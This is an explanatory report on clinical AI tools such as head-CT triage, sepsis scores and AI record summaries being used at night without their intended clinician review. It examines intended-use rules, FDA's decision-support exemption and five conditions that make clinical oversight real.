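# Clinical AI Run Overnight Without the Clinician Oversight It Was Designed For

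## Clinical AI tools, the clinicians who check them, and the night shift

Clinical AI tools are programs that analyse a patient's scans, measurements or records and produce output used in care, such as a warning, a marked-up image, a risk score or a draft note. Manufacturers test and sell many of them on the condition that a qualified clinician checks the result. Most hospital specialists work during the day, but the software produces results in the same way at night. The clinician the manufacturer expected to check them may then be at home, in another city or off duty until morning, and the person on duty may have less specialised training.

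In this hypothetical case, a hospital runs a triage tool on its head CT scans. The software checks each scan for signs of bleeding inside the skull and, if it finds any, flags the scan and moves it to the top of the radiologist's list. The manufacturer supplies the tool on the condition that a radiologist reads every scan, flagged or not. A radiologist is on site from 08:00 to 20:00. Overnight, an emergency physician is on site, and a radiologist on call at home will open the images if somebody rings. The software keeps running overnight, and its flags also appear on a screen in the emergency department. At 02:00, the emergency physician can see which patients' scans are flagged, but the radiologist whose list the software is sorting is asleep. The full reports come after 08:00.

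### The tools and their usual checkers

Image triage software, the kind in the constructed case, changes the order in which scans are read but leaves every scan for a clinician to read, so the radiologist working through the list is the check. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, answered by the clinical directors of all UK radiology departments, reports that 26% of departments had such software. The college is lukewarm about the benefit so far. Only 23% of the directors whose departments used triage software reported less work for radiologists, and the college asks whether these tools shorten the queue or just reorder it.

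Image detection software marks possible abnormalities on a scan, such as a fracture or a lung nodule, so it affects what the reader sees as well as when. This is the most common use of AI in UK radiology, with 58% of departments using AI to support interpretation. A radiologist, or a radiographer trained in reporting, normally checks the marks. At Kettering General Hospital in England, according to NDTV's *British Health Experts Are Using AI To Spot Lung Cancer Early*, the radiology team assesses each chest X-ray after the software has analysed it and can also bring forward the scans that look most urgent, so one product may support both detection and prioritisation. One radiologist told the college that AI slowed the reading of acute stroke scans because each result had to be checked and was often wrong.

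Deterioration and sepsis scores use numbers instead of images. They combine heart rate, blood pressure, laboratory results and similar data to estimate the risk that a patient is getting worse or has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Simple ones, such as the Modified Early Warning Score, add up points by rules that experts set in advance. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) distinguishes these from newer systems that learn patterns from data. With either kind, the alert usually goes first to a nurse, who can compare it with the patient in the bed, and a physician decides on treatment.

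Language-model assistants generate text, including summaries of records, draft letters and reports, and proposed orders for tests or drugs. Whoever signs or files the result has to check it, whether that is a doctor, a nurse or a member of the clerical staff. Wells and Park begin with a fictional nurse, a composite of real nurses' experiences, who spends part of her 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. shift searching AI summaries and AI-generated orders for mistakes. Her task differs from a radiologist's glance at a flag because any sentence in a draft can be wrong, and she can only find out by going back to the record, which the software was meant to spare her from reading.

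### What a flag is worth

Four measures describe how far anyone can rely on a tool that flags a condition:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool leaves unflagged.
- Prevalence is the share of all the patients examined who have the condition.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct.

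In a recent study, researchers at Northwell Health, a US hospital network, ran an algorithm from the company Aidoc on 3,856 CT scans of the brain's blood vessels to find aneurysms, weak spots where an artery wall bulges. Radiologists read the same scans without seeing the algorithm's alerts, and specialist neuroradiologists settled the disagreements. Russo reports in *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* that the algorithm had a higher sensitivity than the radiologists (84.6% against 71.8%) but a lower positive predictive value (78.2% against 92.7%). It found 55 aneurysms missing from the radiologists' reports, raised 46 false alarms, and missed 30 aneurysms that the radiologists found.

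Those counts are consistent if 195 of the scans showed an aneurysm, which puts the prevalence at about 5% and the algorithm's specificity at nearly 99%. More than a fifth of the flags were still wrong, because scans without an aneurysm outnumbered scans with one by almost nineteen to one, so even a small error rate produced many false alarms. Both sensitivities are probably slightly too high, because the neuroradiologists reviewed only the disagreements, and an aneurysm that both the algorithm and the radiologist missed was never counted.

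Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]. Suppose the triage tool in the hypothetical hospital has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, figures chosen for easy arithmetic. Over 1,000 head scans, it would perform as follows.

| Prevalence of bleeding | Scans with bleeding | Flagged correctly | Missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
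|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 50% |
| 2% | 20 | 18 | 2 | 98 | about 16% |

The software is the same in both rows, but if patients scanned at night differ from those scanned by day, a flag at 02:00 indicates a different probability of bleeding than a flag at noon. The column of missed cases matters as much for the emergency physician. At 10% prevalence, the tool leaves 820 scans unflagged, and ten of those show bleeding. By day, the radiologist reads all ten while working through the list.

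### What changes at night

Nurses work in shifts, so a sepsis alert at 03:00 still reaches a nurse on the ward, though with fewer doctors to call on. The usual reader of a scan is more often absent. According to *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (Aquino, Shah and Kaplan, 2025), the radiology literature commonly defines "after hours" as 5 p.m. to 8 a.m., which is fifteen hours of every weekday.

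Hospitals cover those hours in several ways and often combine them. A radiologist in training may give a preliminary reading, which guides treatment until a senior radiologist issues the final report. A teleradiology company, whose radiologists read scans remotely, may supply a preliminary or final report. Some hospitals keep a senior radiologist on site all night, and others have one read from home. In the surveys of children's imaging that Aquino and colleagues review, 38–43% of institutions relied on trainees alone for at least part of the after-hours period and 20–30% used teleradiology. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, hospitals' own staff report 62% of UK CT scans within their contracted hours, outside companies report about 28%, and staff on paid overtime report the rest. Those figures cover day and night together, so they don't show how much of the outside reading happens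 at night.

Among overnight arrangements, preliminary reading by trainees has the best recent data. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) examined the emergency CT and MRI scans from 21 consecutive nights in 2022 at Nottingham University Hospitals, a large English teaching trust. Consultants (fully qualified specialists) gave the first reading of only 11 scans. Trainees read 993 others, which consultants reviewed the next morning. The consultants disagreed in some respect with 144 of those reports (14.5%), and in 56 cases (5.6%) the difference could have changed the patient's treatment. Head and brain scans made up half the workload and produced 8 of the 18 major discrepancies. In four out of five serious discrepancies, the trainee had not mentioned the finding at all.

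A two-year follow-up of the discrepant cases found no documented harm. Dean and colleagues suggest that the morning review may explain this, but do not claim to have shown it. The study covered one trust for three weeks, one trainee graded the discrepancies, and it measured disagreement with a consultant rather than error against a proven diagnosis. It is still a useful baseline for the constructed hospital, because the Nottingham trainees were training in radiology and the emergency physician looking at a head scan at 02:00 would presumably do no better.

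Tiredness explains less of this than one might expect. In an experiment described by Aquino and colleagues, the same radiologists read bone X-rays after nine-hour day and night shifts. They were less accurate after the night shift and took about 36 seconds per case instead of 25. But in routine work, the rate of major discrepancies is almost the same at night (0.14%) as by day (0.13%) for X-rays, ultrasound and CT. The gap is wider for MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, at 0.23% by night and 0.15% by day. In Nottingham the hour of the night made no detectable difference.

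Who reads the scan seems to matter more. Klein, Offiah and colleagues (2025), in *On-call or not on-call, what difference does it make in paediatric radiology?*, asked European doctors who reports children's scans in their hospitals. Of 27 respondents at university hospitals, 25 said paediatric radiologists did so during office hours, and five said they did so during on-call hours. Paediatric radiologists then reviewed 464 on-call examinations and disagreed with 17% of the first reports by trainees but 37% of those by general radiologists. Only seven reviewers took part, and they could see who had written the first report, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Even so, the difference suggests that knowing a radiologist was available is not enough, because the radiologist's specialty may also matter.

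The person on duty also has less help. Scheinfeld and Dym (2021), in *Update on establishing and managing an overnight emergency radiology division*, describe night radiologists who answer telephones and deal with reactions to contrast agents because there are few support staff, and who have no subspecialist nearby to take difficult cases. Scheinfeld and Dym recommend AI that reorders a busy worklist. This is sensible where a radiologist is there to read the list, but only two thirds of respondents to the German survey in *CT imaging in post-resuscitation care of non-traumatic resuscitation room patients* had one available to the emergency department 24 hours a day. The emergency physician in the constructed case may also be absent. Camargo, Boggs and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of 24/7 Attending Physician Coverage in US Emergency Departments, 2022*, found that 344 of 4,621 US emergency departments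 (7.4%) did not have an attending (fully qualified) physician on duty around the clock. Most were small and rural, and ten of them lacked even a round-the-clock voice link to a physician elsewhere.

Such shortages create a market for AI tools. Teleradiology companies have started to offer AI software and mobile apps for emergency scans, according to *Emergency radiology*, a roadmap for radiology departments. Kettering's managers are discussing whether to pass the chest X-ray software's findings to the emergency department, according to *క్యాన్సర్ను ముందే పసిగడుతున్న ఏఐ!* in the Telugu-language outlet Sakshi. They hope this will help staff spot acute problems sooner, especially at night, but insist that clinicians must still review every X-ray. How closely the plan resembles the constructed case depends on when that review happens. If it happens the next morning, after the emergency team has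 sent the patient home or started treatment, it is a delayed review. Clinicians can then correct the record and call the patient back, but they cannot stop the first decision.

### Documented incidents

One web search and two news searches found no documented incident in which a hospital ran a supervised tool at night without its supervisor. This is only weak evidence that it does not happen, because the searches did not cover the medical literature index PubMed or the adverse-event reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects on medical devices. Hospitals may also not record such events in a way that makes them findable. If a tool failed to flag a scan and a bleed was missed, for example, the hospital's records would probably mention the missed bleed but not the tool. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that existing safety systems may miss AI-related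 errors unless hospitals adjust them, and advises adding AI categories to incident reporting.

The argument therefore relies on closely related evidence, including an FDA letter on stroke triage software and a study of night shifts in Milan, both discussed below. There are also two smaller events, one in which a human check worked and one in which it failed, though neither is reported to have happened at night. In the first, at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, a sepsis alert, reportedly from an AI system, set off an urgent protocol that included intravenous fluids for an older patient with a dialysis catheter. A nurse, Adam Hart, objected that the fluids could dangerously overload the patient, and a physician ordered a different treatment. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) records the episode from his account in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026). The outcome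 depended on a nurse who knew enough about the patient to doubt the alert and a physician with the authority to change the order.

In the second, a London man in his twenties was invited to diabetic eye screening in 2025 although he did not have diabetes. An AI summary in his medical record had recorded a hospital visit for tonsillitis as chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes. *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?*, a post on the blog rationals, gives the health service's explanation that a staff member responsible for checking such summaries noticed problems in the draft, was distracted, and saved the original instead of the corrected version. The health service's representative also described the practice's use of AI as supervised.

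## What an intended-use statement covers and what it leaves out

Whether the hypothetical hospital is misusing its triage tool at 02:00 depends first on what the manufacturer offered the tool for. Regulators call this the intended use, or the intended purpose in EU law. They determine it from the manufacturer's words and conduct, so a hospital cannot change it just by using the tool differently.

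### Three definitions

National regulators agree on common concepts through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). Its *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) defines intended use as the manufacturer's objective intent for a product, as it appears in the specifications, instructions and other information the manufacturer supplies. The intent is "objective" in that an outsider can establish it from this material, regardless of what the company privately hoped.

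Van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues (2024), in *How AI should be used in radiology*, quote the EU Medical Device Regulation's definition of intended use, which covers the label, the instructions for use, promotional and sales material, and the manufacturer's own clinical evaluation.

Under US federal regulations on device labelling, a device's intended use depends on the objective intent of the people legally responsible for that labelling. Evidence of that intent can include their statements, the device's design and the circumstances in which they distribute it. Since a 2021 amendment, a company's knowledge that clinicians use its device in an unapproved way has not been enough by itself to make that use an intended one.

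If the vendor of the head-CT tool learns that the hospital shows the flags on a screen in the emergency department, that knowledge alone would not make emergency physicians intended users under the US rule. A regulator would have a much stronger case that they were if the vendor's staff had installed the screen and recommended it for nights without a radiologist. In the EU, a sales brochure with the same advice would itself be part of the evidence.

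### The seven elements

IMDRF lists seven key elements of an intended-use statement. The table applies them to an invented statement for the head-CT tool.

| Element | Invented statement | Situation at 02:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical purpose | Triage: bringing suspected bleeds forward for reading | Nobody is reading the list |
| Disease or condition | Bleeding inside the skull | Unchanged |
| Patient population | Adults having a head CT scan | Unchanged |
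| Users | Radiologists | An emergency physician sees the flags and may act on them |
| Use environment | Hospital radiology department | The flags also appear in the emergency department |
| Contraindications | Recent brain surgery | Unchanged |
| Function, including inputs, outputs and place in the workflow | CT images go in and a flag comes out; a radiologist reads every scan | The radiologist reads the scans after 08:00 |

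Four of the seven entries apply differently at night, but neither the list nor IMDRF's sample statement includes hours, staffing levels or a deadline for review. IMDRF raises these matters elsewhere, in the questions it suggests for a manufacturer's risk analysis. These include whether the software brings a service to a place where it would otherwise require an expert on site, whether the user has enough time to review the basis for the output, and whether the person in the loop is a health professional. All of this is optional, since the document has no legal force, and a hospital may never see the manufacturer's answers.

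### When the same software is a different device

According to IMDRF, "Two otherwise identical products with different intended contexts of use are distinct devices". The context includes the user, the environment, the timing of the output and its role in the patient's care. The same code can therefore carry different risks and need different evidence in different contexts.

One IMDRF example, which is close to the night-time problem, describes a program that highlights trends in data from a wearable monitor for people with heart failure. In one version only the patient sees the trends, and in the other a clinician sees them too. IMDRF reasons that including the clinician may make some hazards less likely, because the clinician is trained to interpret the data and the patient does not have to decide alone when to call a doctor. It adds that a trained user does not always lower the risk. In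 the constructed hospital, the software stays on every evening after the specialist who can interpret its output goes home.

The word "intended" limits this argument. IMDRF is describing two products that a manufacturer offers for two contexts, and a hospital does not legally create a second device by using the first without a radiologist. The reasoning about evidence still applies, though. Test results for a flag that a radiologist receives do not show how the same flag performs when an emergency physician receives it.

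IMDRF also distinguishes four degrees of autonomy:

- With an autonomous output, the software affects care without any user stepping in.
- With a conditionally autonomous output, it does so only for certain results or circumstances.
- With a supervised output, it acts without approval, but a user is watching and can stop it.
- With a non-autonomous output, a user weighs the result while making the decision.

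By day, the head-CT tool is roughly a supervised one, because it reorders the list without asking and the radiologist can ignore the order. At night, no specialist looks at an unflagged scan until morning unless somebody rings. The tool then resembles IMDRF's example of a program that searches health records for prediabetes and shows clinicians only the patients above a threshold, which IMDRF classes as conditionally autonomous. IMDRF considers the risk there fairly low because the result is routine and the clinician has time to review it. Neither is true of a suspected brain bleed. The unflagged scan would have waited for its full report even without the software, but the added danger is that the emergency physician decides not to ring the radiologist at home because there is no flag.

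### Indications, instructions and validated scope

Several neighbouring terms are easy to confuse with intended use.

- Indications are the diseases or conditions, and often the patients, for which the manufacturer offers the device. Some countries treat them separately from the device's function, while IMDRF puts both in one statement.
- Contraindications are circumstances in which nobody should use the device, usually because the risk outweighs the benefit.
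- Instructions for use explain how to operate the device. In the EU they are also evidence of the intended purpose, so a condition that appears only in the manual can still count.
- Validated scope is the set of operating conditions for which test evidence exists.

The difference between intended use and validated scope is especially large for triage tools. *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2023) notes that the core study FDA requires before clearing such a tool tests the software on its own. A manufacturer can therefore name radiologists as the intended users without having measured how they perform with the software's flags. A hospital that gives the flags to emergency physicians instead is outside the intended use, and the core study did not test how those physicians perform with the software either.

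### Names for use outside the label

Off-label use means using an authorised device outside its authorised intended use, regardless of the user's motives or the results. If the label lists radiologists as the users, an emergency physician who starts treatment because of a flag is using the tool off-label, even when the flag is correct.

"Use error" is a narrower term, which IEC 62366-1, the international standard on the usability of medical devices, applies to something a user does, or fails to do, that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. In the constructed hospital, the obvious example is a physician who takes a missing flag to mean a normal scan, which the triage tool was never meant to indicate, and sends the patient home.

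The same standard reserves "abnormal use" for deliberate acts or omissions that violate normal use and that the manufacturer could not reasonably control further through user interface design. Disabling a lock that kept flags off the emergency department's screen would fit this definition. A physician's reading a flag would not if the vendor had supplied the screen without a lock, because the vendor could easily have added one. Manufacturers would prefer to class night-time reliance on flags as abnormal use and leave the hospital responsible for it.

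ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. Such misuse can be deliberate or accidental. In the final draft of its guidance on machine learning in medical devices, ISO (2026) stresses that it includes use error, for example when users lack information about how the device works. Manufacturers have to document foreseeable misuse and look for the hazards it creates.

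An emergency physician alone with a patient at 02:00, with no radiologist available, will predictably look at the software's flag. Manufacturers have also had a public hint that users may expect too much of such tools. McNamara and colleagues cite a letter in which FDA reminded health care providers that triage software for blocked brain arteries is not diagnostic and cannot rule out a blockage. A manufacturer of head-CT triage software would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen similar reliance on its own product.

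One event can fall under several of these terms. When the physician discharges a patient because no flag appeared, that is off-label use because the authorisation does not cover it. It is also a use error, because something went wrong between the person and the device, and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the manufacturer should have considered in its risk analysis.

### What published statements contain

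Real intended-use statements are often much less detailed than the invented one in the table. Van Leeuwen and colleagues found this when they collected the statements of AI radiology products with a CE mark, which a device needs for sale in the EU. A public database listed 203 such products in 2022. Vendors supplied statements for 157, and the team analysed 139 after removing duplicates and discontinued products.

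The team judged each statement's completeness by checking for six items. They took the items from international standards because the definition in the EU regulation does not list what a statement should contain. Three of the researchers first scored the same 30 statements and agreed on how to apply the items, then divided up the rest and met to discuss doubtful cases. Only seven statements contained all six items. The other 132 (95%) were incomplete, and 78 of those contained three or fewer.

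| Item | Present, all 139 products | Present, 18 triage products |
|---|---|---|
| Medical indication | 64% | 94% |
| Part of the body | 83% | 94% |
| Patient population | 21% | 11% |
| User profile | 58% | 94% |
| Use environment | 17% | 17% |
| Operating principle | 83% | 100% |

Among vendors of triage products, 17 of 18 described the intended user, which is the item that matters most at night, but only three described the environment. A hospital can therefore usually find out who should use a triage tool, but seldom whether the vendor intended it for an emergency department. Even a statement that covered all six items would not settle whether the tool can be used at night, because hours and staffing are not among them.

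Van Leeuwen and colleagues also found disclaimers in 56 statements and judged that 13 of them contradicted the product's claims. The vendor of one chest X-ray tool said it would list suspected findings and show where they were, but also said it was not for diagnosis or for help in planning care. Seven of the contradictory disclaimers told users to follow the standard of care. This is poor guidance for a physician without a radiologist, since the standard of care may be to have a radiologist read the scan.

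The percentages describe what vendors sent to a website in 2022. The vendors of 46 products sent nothing, and some of the missing details may have been in the instructions for use. The scoring was also lenient in that it recorded whether an item was present, not how precisely the vendor described it. Most of the products (107 of 139) held certificates under the EU's older directive, so newer statements could be better. Of the 32 products certified under the current regulation, six had a statement that described the environment, and none of those six was among the nine products in the higher of the two risk classes.

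In the US, McNamara and colleagues examined FDA's summaries for 104 AI products that help interpret medical images, cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. Of these, 59% were triage tools, including all 14 products for bleeding inside the skull. Only one application allowed the software to interpret an examination without a clinician. The study is a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, and FDA may have cleared other kinds of product in the three years since the period it covers. The constructed case is still realistic, because a US hospital shopping for brain-bleed software in late 2023 would have found only triage tools, which are authorised to reorder a clinician's work.

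Those tools also give a non-specialist little to work with. A triage product typically labels a scan as flagged or unflagged, and McNamara and colleagues note that it does not mark where the suspected problem is. A radiologist hardly needs the location marked, because they will read the whole scan next. An emergency physician has to either decide whether to trust the result or search the images for something that a specialist might find hard to see.

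### The US exemption for software that a clinician can check

In the US, some decision-support software escapes device regulation altogether because a clinician can check its reasoning. Congress created this exemption in 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act. Software qualifies only if it meets four conditions:

1. The manufacturer does not intend it to analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from monitoring equipment.
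2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health care professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the agency's current interpretation of these conditions. FDA issued this revision on 6 January and replaced it with a corrected version on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers can use it to see which products the agency expects to regulate.

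The head-CT tool fails the first condition because it analyses images, so it is a device day and night. The exemption matters more for software that works from written records, including some language-model assistants. At FDA's public briefing in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an agency official said that a function built on a large language model may meet the fourth condition if it gives the professional enough information to review the basis for its recommendations.

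FDA does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive task meets the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency adds that urgent situations increase automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion. This can lead people to follow wrong advice or to do nothing because no prompt appeared, as when a missing flag reassures a physician.

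In FDA's examples, software that uses a patient's records to detect stroke or sepsis and raise an alert is a device. So is software that uses a radiologist's score of a head CT in a suspected stroke to indicate whether to start a particular drug, even though it doesn't process the image itself. A program that lists treatment options from clinical guidelines for an adult with symptoms of pneumonia can be exempt if it also meets the fourth condition.

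The boundary is still unclear. FDA's 2022 guidance discussed time-critical decisions under the third condition, and the 2026 revision moved them to the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds that the overall approach stayed the same and that FDA still did not explain when a decision becomes time-critical. FDA staff clarified this only a little in the March briefing. They explained that software predicting a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours fails the fourth condition, but that not every recommendation about harm within 24 hours does. Use in acute care also does not by itself make software a device.

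Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) also objects to the reasoning. The law firm points out that physicians make urgent decisions all the time and that FDA's only citation for automation bias is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. The complaint about the citation is fair, but it does not show that the agency is wrong. Physicians' experience with urgent decisions also does not address the narrower point that a physician in a hurry has less time to check how the software reached its recommendation.

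#### Does the exemption end when nobody reviews?

One could argue that this software should lose its exemption and count as a device on nights when no professional checks it. Congress left it unregulated because a professional could check it, and on those nights that reason would no longer hold.

A hospital's rota does not change whether software meets the statute's fourth condition, because that condition concerns what the manufacturer intends the software to enable. A program that shows its sources and reasoning still does so at 03:00, when nobody is looking. A manufacturer also could not keep track of a legal status that changed with each ward's staffing. The result would be different if the manufacturer sold the program for hours when no professional would review its recommendations, because it would then be hard to claim that the product was intended to support a professional's independent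 review.

The argument is much stronger when applied to safety. Suppose the pneumonia program is exempt, and a hospital sets the first option on its list to start automatically overnight, with a physician reviewing the orders at 08:00. FDA did not examine the program before sale because a clinician was supposed to be able to check it, but no clinician does so before the patient receives the drug. If the hospital used an authorised device this way, a regulator would at least have reviewed the device. The hospital therefore has more reason to worry about using exempt software without prior clinician review, although the software's maker has fewer legal obligations.

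FDA's test also does not account for a shortage of time that is common at night. The agency asks whether the decision itself is time-critical. A single doctor covering several wards may have no time to review even a non-urgent recommendation, but the software remains exempt because the shortage comes from the rota.

### Does an absent clinician breach a statement without hours?

Overnight use can fall outside an intended-use statement that doesn't mention hours, but only if the statement assigns a task to a particular kind of person and somebody acts on the output before that person has done the task. The wording on users and workflow therefore matters more than the absence of hours.

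In the constructed case, the manufacturer's intended-use statement requires a radiologist to read every scan. An emergency physician who treats or discharges a patient based on the software's flags is using them outside that statement, whatever the time of day. Letting the software sort the list overnight is harder to fault, because a radiologist does eventually read every scan and the statement sets no deadline. The manufacturer might rightly object that moving a scan up the list is pointless when nobody is working through it, but the statement does not forbid the sorting.

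Broader wording can permit what the hospital is doing. Van Leeuwen and colleagues quote a statement that describes the users of a chest X-ray tool as medical professionals credentialed by their institutions to review chest radiographs. An emergency physician with that credential is an intended user at any hour, so using the tool without a radiologist does not breach the statement. That does not establish that a quick look by the physician is adequate review.

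A manufacturer can also rule out night-time emergency use without mentioning staff. Another statement in the same study limits a device to patients whose condition is not life-threatening and to decisions that are not time-critical. Few patients having an emergency head scan for a suspected bleed would qualify, day or night.

The least informative example that van Leeuwen and colleagues give describes a product only as software for prioritising radiographs and emphasising abnormalities. It names no user, setting or workflow, so using the product without a radiologist cannot breach it. The hospital would need to check the instructions and sales material, and ask the manufacturer what role the radiologist has in its risk analysis. ISO lists human oversight with a means of intervening among the protective measures that a manufacturer can use to reduce risk. If the manufacturer relied on a radiologist's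 prompt reading as one of these measures, the hospital has removed that measure at night, even though it has complied with the intended-use statement.

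## When a clinician's involvement counts as oversight

A manufacturer that counts a radiologist's reading as a protective measure expects the radiologist to notice a wrong result and prevent harm. Whether a clinician oversees the triage tool depends on what they can see, judge and change before a patient is harmed. The managers of the hypothetical hospital could therefore truthfully say that clinicians are involved around the clock even if none of them oversees the tool.

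### Five conditions

Oversight of a clinical AI tool requires:

1. Visibility: the reviewer sees the tool's output.
2. Competence: the reviewer can judge whether the output is right.
3. Independent information: the reviewer knows something relevant besides the output.
4. Time: the reviewer can act before harm occurs.
5. Authority: the reviewer can overrule the output.

A clinician overseeing a triage tool has to read the scans it doesn't flag as well as those it does, because a reviewer who opens only flagged scans can correct false alarms but never sees a bleed the tool missed. The output also has to be specific enough to check. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, told Scientific American that alerts from a wearable monitor reported changes in vital signs without specifics, and that she often followed them up and found nothing. The hospital dropped the device after a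 pilot.

A clinician's involvement counts as oversight only if the clinician is competent at the task the software performs. An emergency physician can judge better than most radiologists whether a patient needs fluids, but may overlook a thin layer of blood on a head CT. One objection is that this requirement keeps the software out of the hospitals that most want it, because they lack clinicians with the relevant competence. That may justify using the software without a specialist, but only if it performs well enough alone, because the person present cannot correct its mistakes.

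A reviewer without independent information has no grounds for accepting or rejecting a result. Suppose half of all flags for bleeding are correct and a physician knows only that a patient's scan was flagged. If she agrees with the flag, the probability of bleeding is still 50%. If she rejects some flags, she can only pick them at random. The images, the patient's history or an examination would give her something to compare with the flag. A second display of the same data helps less, because a loose sensor would distort both the score and the numbers on the screen. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, says in Scientific American that models mostly analyse electronic records, which leave out how patients answer questions or walk.

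The time available for review depends on when somebody will act on the output. If software marks a possible lung nodule on a chest X-ray at 02:00, a radiologist who reads the image at 08:00 is usually early enough, because nobody would have started treatment overnight. If an emergency physician sends a patient home at 02:30 because the software didn't flag the head scan, a radiologist who reads the scan at 08:00 is reviewing it five and a half hours after that decision.

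A reviewer without the authority to correct an AI's output may notice an error and still have to act on that output. The correction also has to take effect. The staff member who checked the London man's AI summary had the authority to correct it and did so, but then saved the uncorrected version.

These five conditions are necessary, but a reviewer who meets them all can still accept a wrong result. A hospital can divide the conditions among several people, as long as whoever spots a problem can reach whoever has the power to act on it.

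### Six arrangements for the night

The table applies the conditions to six ways of involving a clinician at night.

| Arrangement | Visibility | Competence | Independent information | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reads every scan from home within minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes, the images | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency physician sees only the flag | Yes | No, for head scans | Partly: the patient but not the images | Yes | Yes |
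| Nurse follows a protocol that an alert sets off | Yes | Partly | Yes, the patient | Yes | No |
| Remote centre watches many patients | Yes | Usually | Partly: data but not the patient | Depends on workload | Partly: can call the ward |
| Specialist reviews at 08:00 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if somebody has already acted | Yes |
| Nobody reads the output before filing | No | None | None | None | None |

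Only the radiologist reading from home meets all five, and only because she reads every scan. Oversight is weaker at the hypothetical hospital, where the radiologist opens the images only if someone calls. If the emergency physician calls only about flagged scans, nobody oversees the rest.

The emergency physician is the hardest case, because she is a doctor who is with the patient and can order any treatment. Her examination can give her good reason to ask for a radiologist's opinion whether or not the scan is flagged, for example if a patient is confused after a fall. But a patient with a small bleed can seem well, so a reassuring examination does not confirm that the AI was right to leave the scan unflagged. Giving her the images would help only if she can read them. A simpler remedy is to require her to ring the radiologist about every head scan, which would create the arrangement in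 the first row.

The specialist at 08:00 falls short as an overseer only when her review comes too late. If nobody will use an overnight summary before the morning round, her review counts as full oversight. An unread output is a bigger problem than it looks, because the day team may mistake an AI summary in the record for a colleague's work. Signing the summary without reading it does not count as oversight.

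### A nurse's refusal and a remote hub

Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse who objected to giving fluids after a sepsis alert, had everything a reviewer needs except the authority to change the treatment. According to Scientific American, the charge nurse told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert. He refused, but the charge nurse could have asked somebody else to do it. The treatment changed because a physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

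The hospital met all five conditions in that case, but it took two people to meet them, and the second was within earshot by luck. On a night shift with fewer doctors nearby, the same objection might not have reached one. A protocol could remove the reliance on luck by letting the bedside nurse pause the treatment and naming a physician to ring. Hart believed the fluids could have led to a life-threatening complication. The hospital would not comment on the case, but told the magazine that AI supports its teams' judgement and does not supersede it.

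St. Luke's, a hospital network in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, relies on a remote centre to help monitor patients. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *St. Luke’s Health Network uses AI tool to reduce cardiac arrests* describes how software from the records company Epic gives each patient a deterioration score from 0 to 100, based on vital signs and laboratory results. When the score rises above 60, the software alerts the centre, where a nurse watches three screens showing every patient's status. It can also alert the ward or the rapid response team directly if a patient is getting worse quickly.

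The hub nurse sees the output and can presumably interpret it, but she cannot see the patient's skin colour or hear slurred speech. If her screens show mainly the data that go into the score, she has little independent information. She also has less time for each patient when several deteriorate together. The arrangement is sound because an alert at St. Luke's brings a competent person with authority to the patient, instead of leading straight to a treatment as the alert in Nevada did. In the newspaper's example, a ward nurse had just noticed a patient's raised heart rate when a critical care doctor arrived at the bedside, because the monitor had detected a drop in oxygen. The doctor could examine the patient, judge the alert and ignore it if it was wrong.

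St. Luke's reports 34% fewer cardiac arrests and 12% fewer rapid response transfers to intensive care between 2022 and 2024, and a rise in survival after cardiac arrest from 24% to 36%. These are the network's own before-and-after figures, and St. Luke's claims only that the approach contributed to the improvements. Without a comparison group, the figures don't show how much of the change came from the score rather than the hub, the faster doctors or anything else that changed in those years. The newspaper gives no separate figures for nights.

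A remote centre can also add to the ward's work. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to assess every one, which takes nurses away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser Permanente replied that care teams make the decisions and that it tests and monitors the systems. On a thinly staffed night, though, the quality of the bedside check depends on how many nurses are free to make it.

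### Assistive and autonomous tools

A reviewer's duties also depend on how the software and the clinician divide the work. IMDRF's four degrees of autonomy are based on whether a user steps in before the output takes effect. Another common classification has three levels, based on who does which part of the task.

- An assistive tool does something that the clinician also does, and the clinician makes the final decision. Software that marks possible fractures on an X-ray is an example.
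- A tool that supplies information autonomously produces something the clinician does not work out separately, such as a deterioration score, and the clinician uses it in a decision.
- A tool that decides autonomously makes the decision, which a clinician or the software then carries out. An example is eye-screening software whose result determines whether a primary care patient goes to a specialist.

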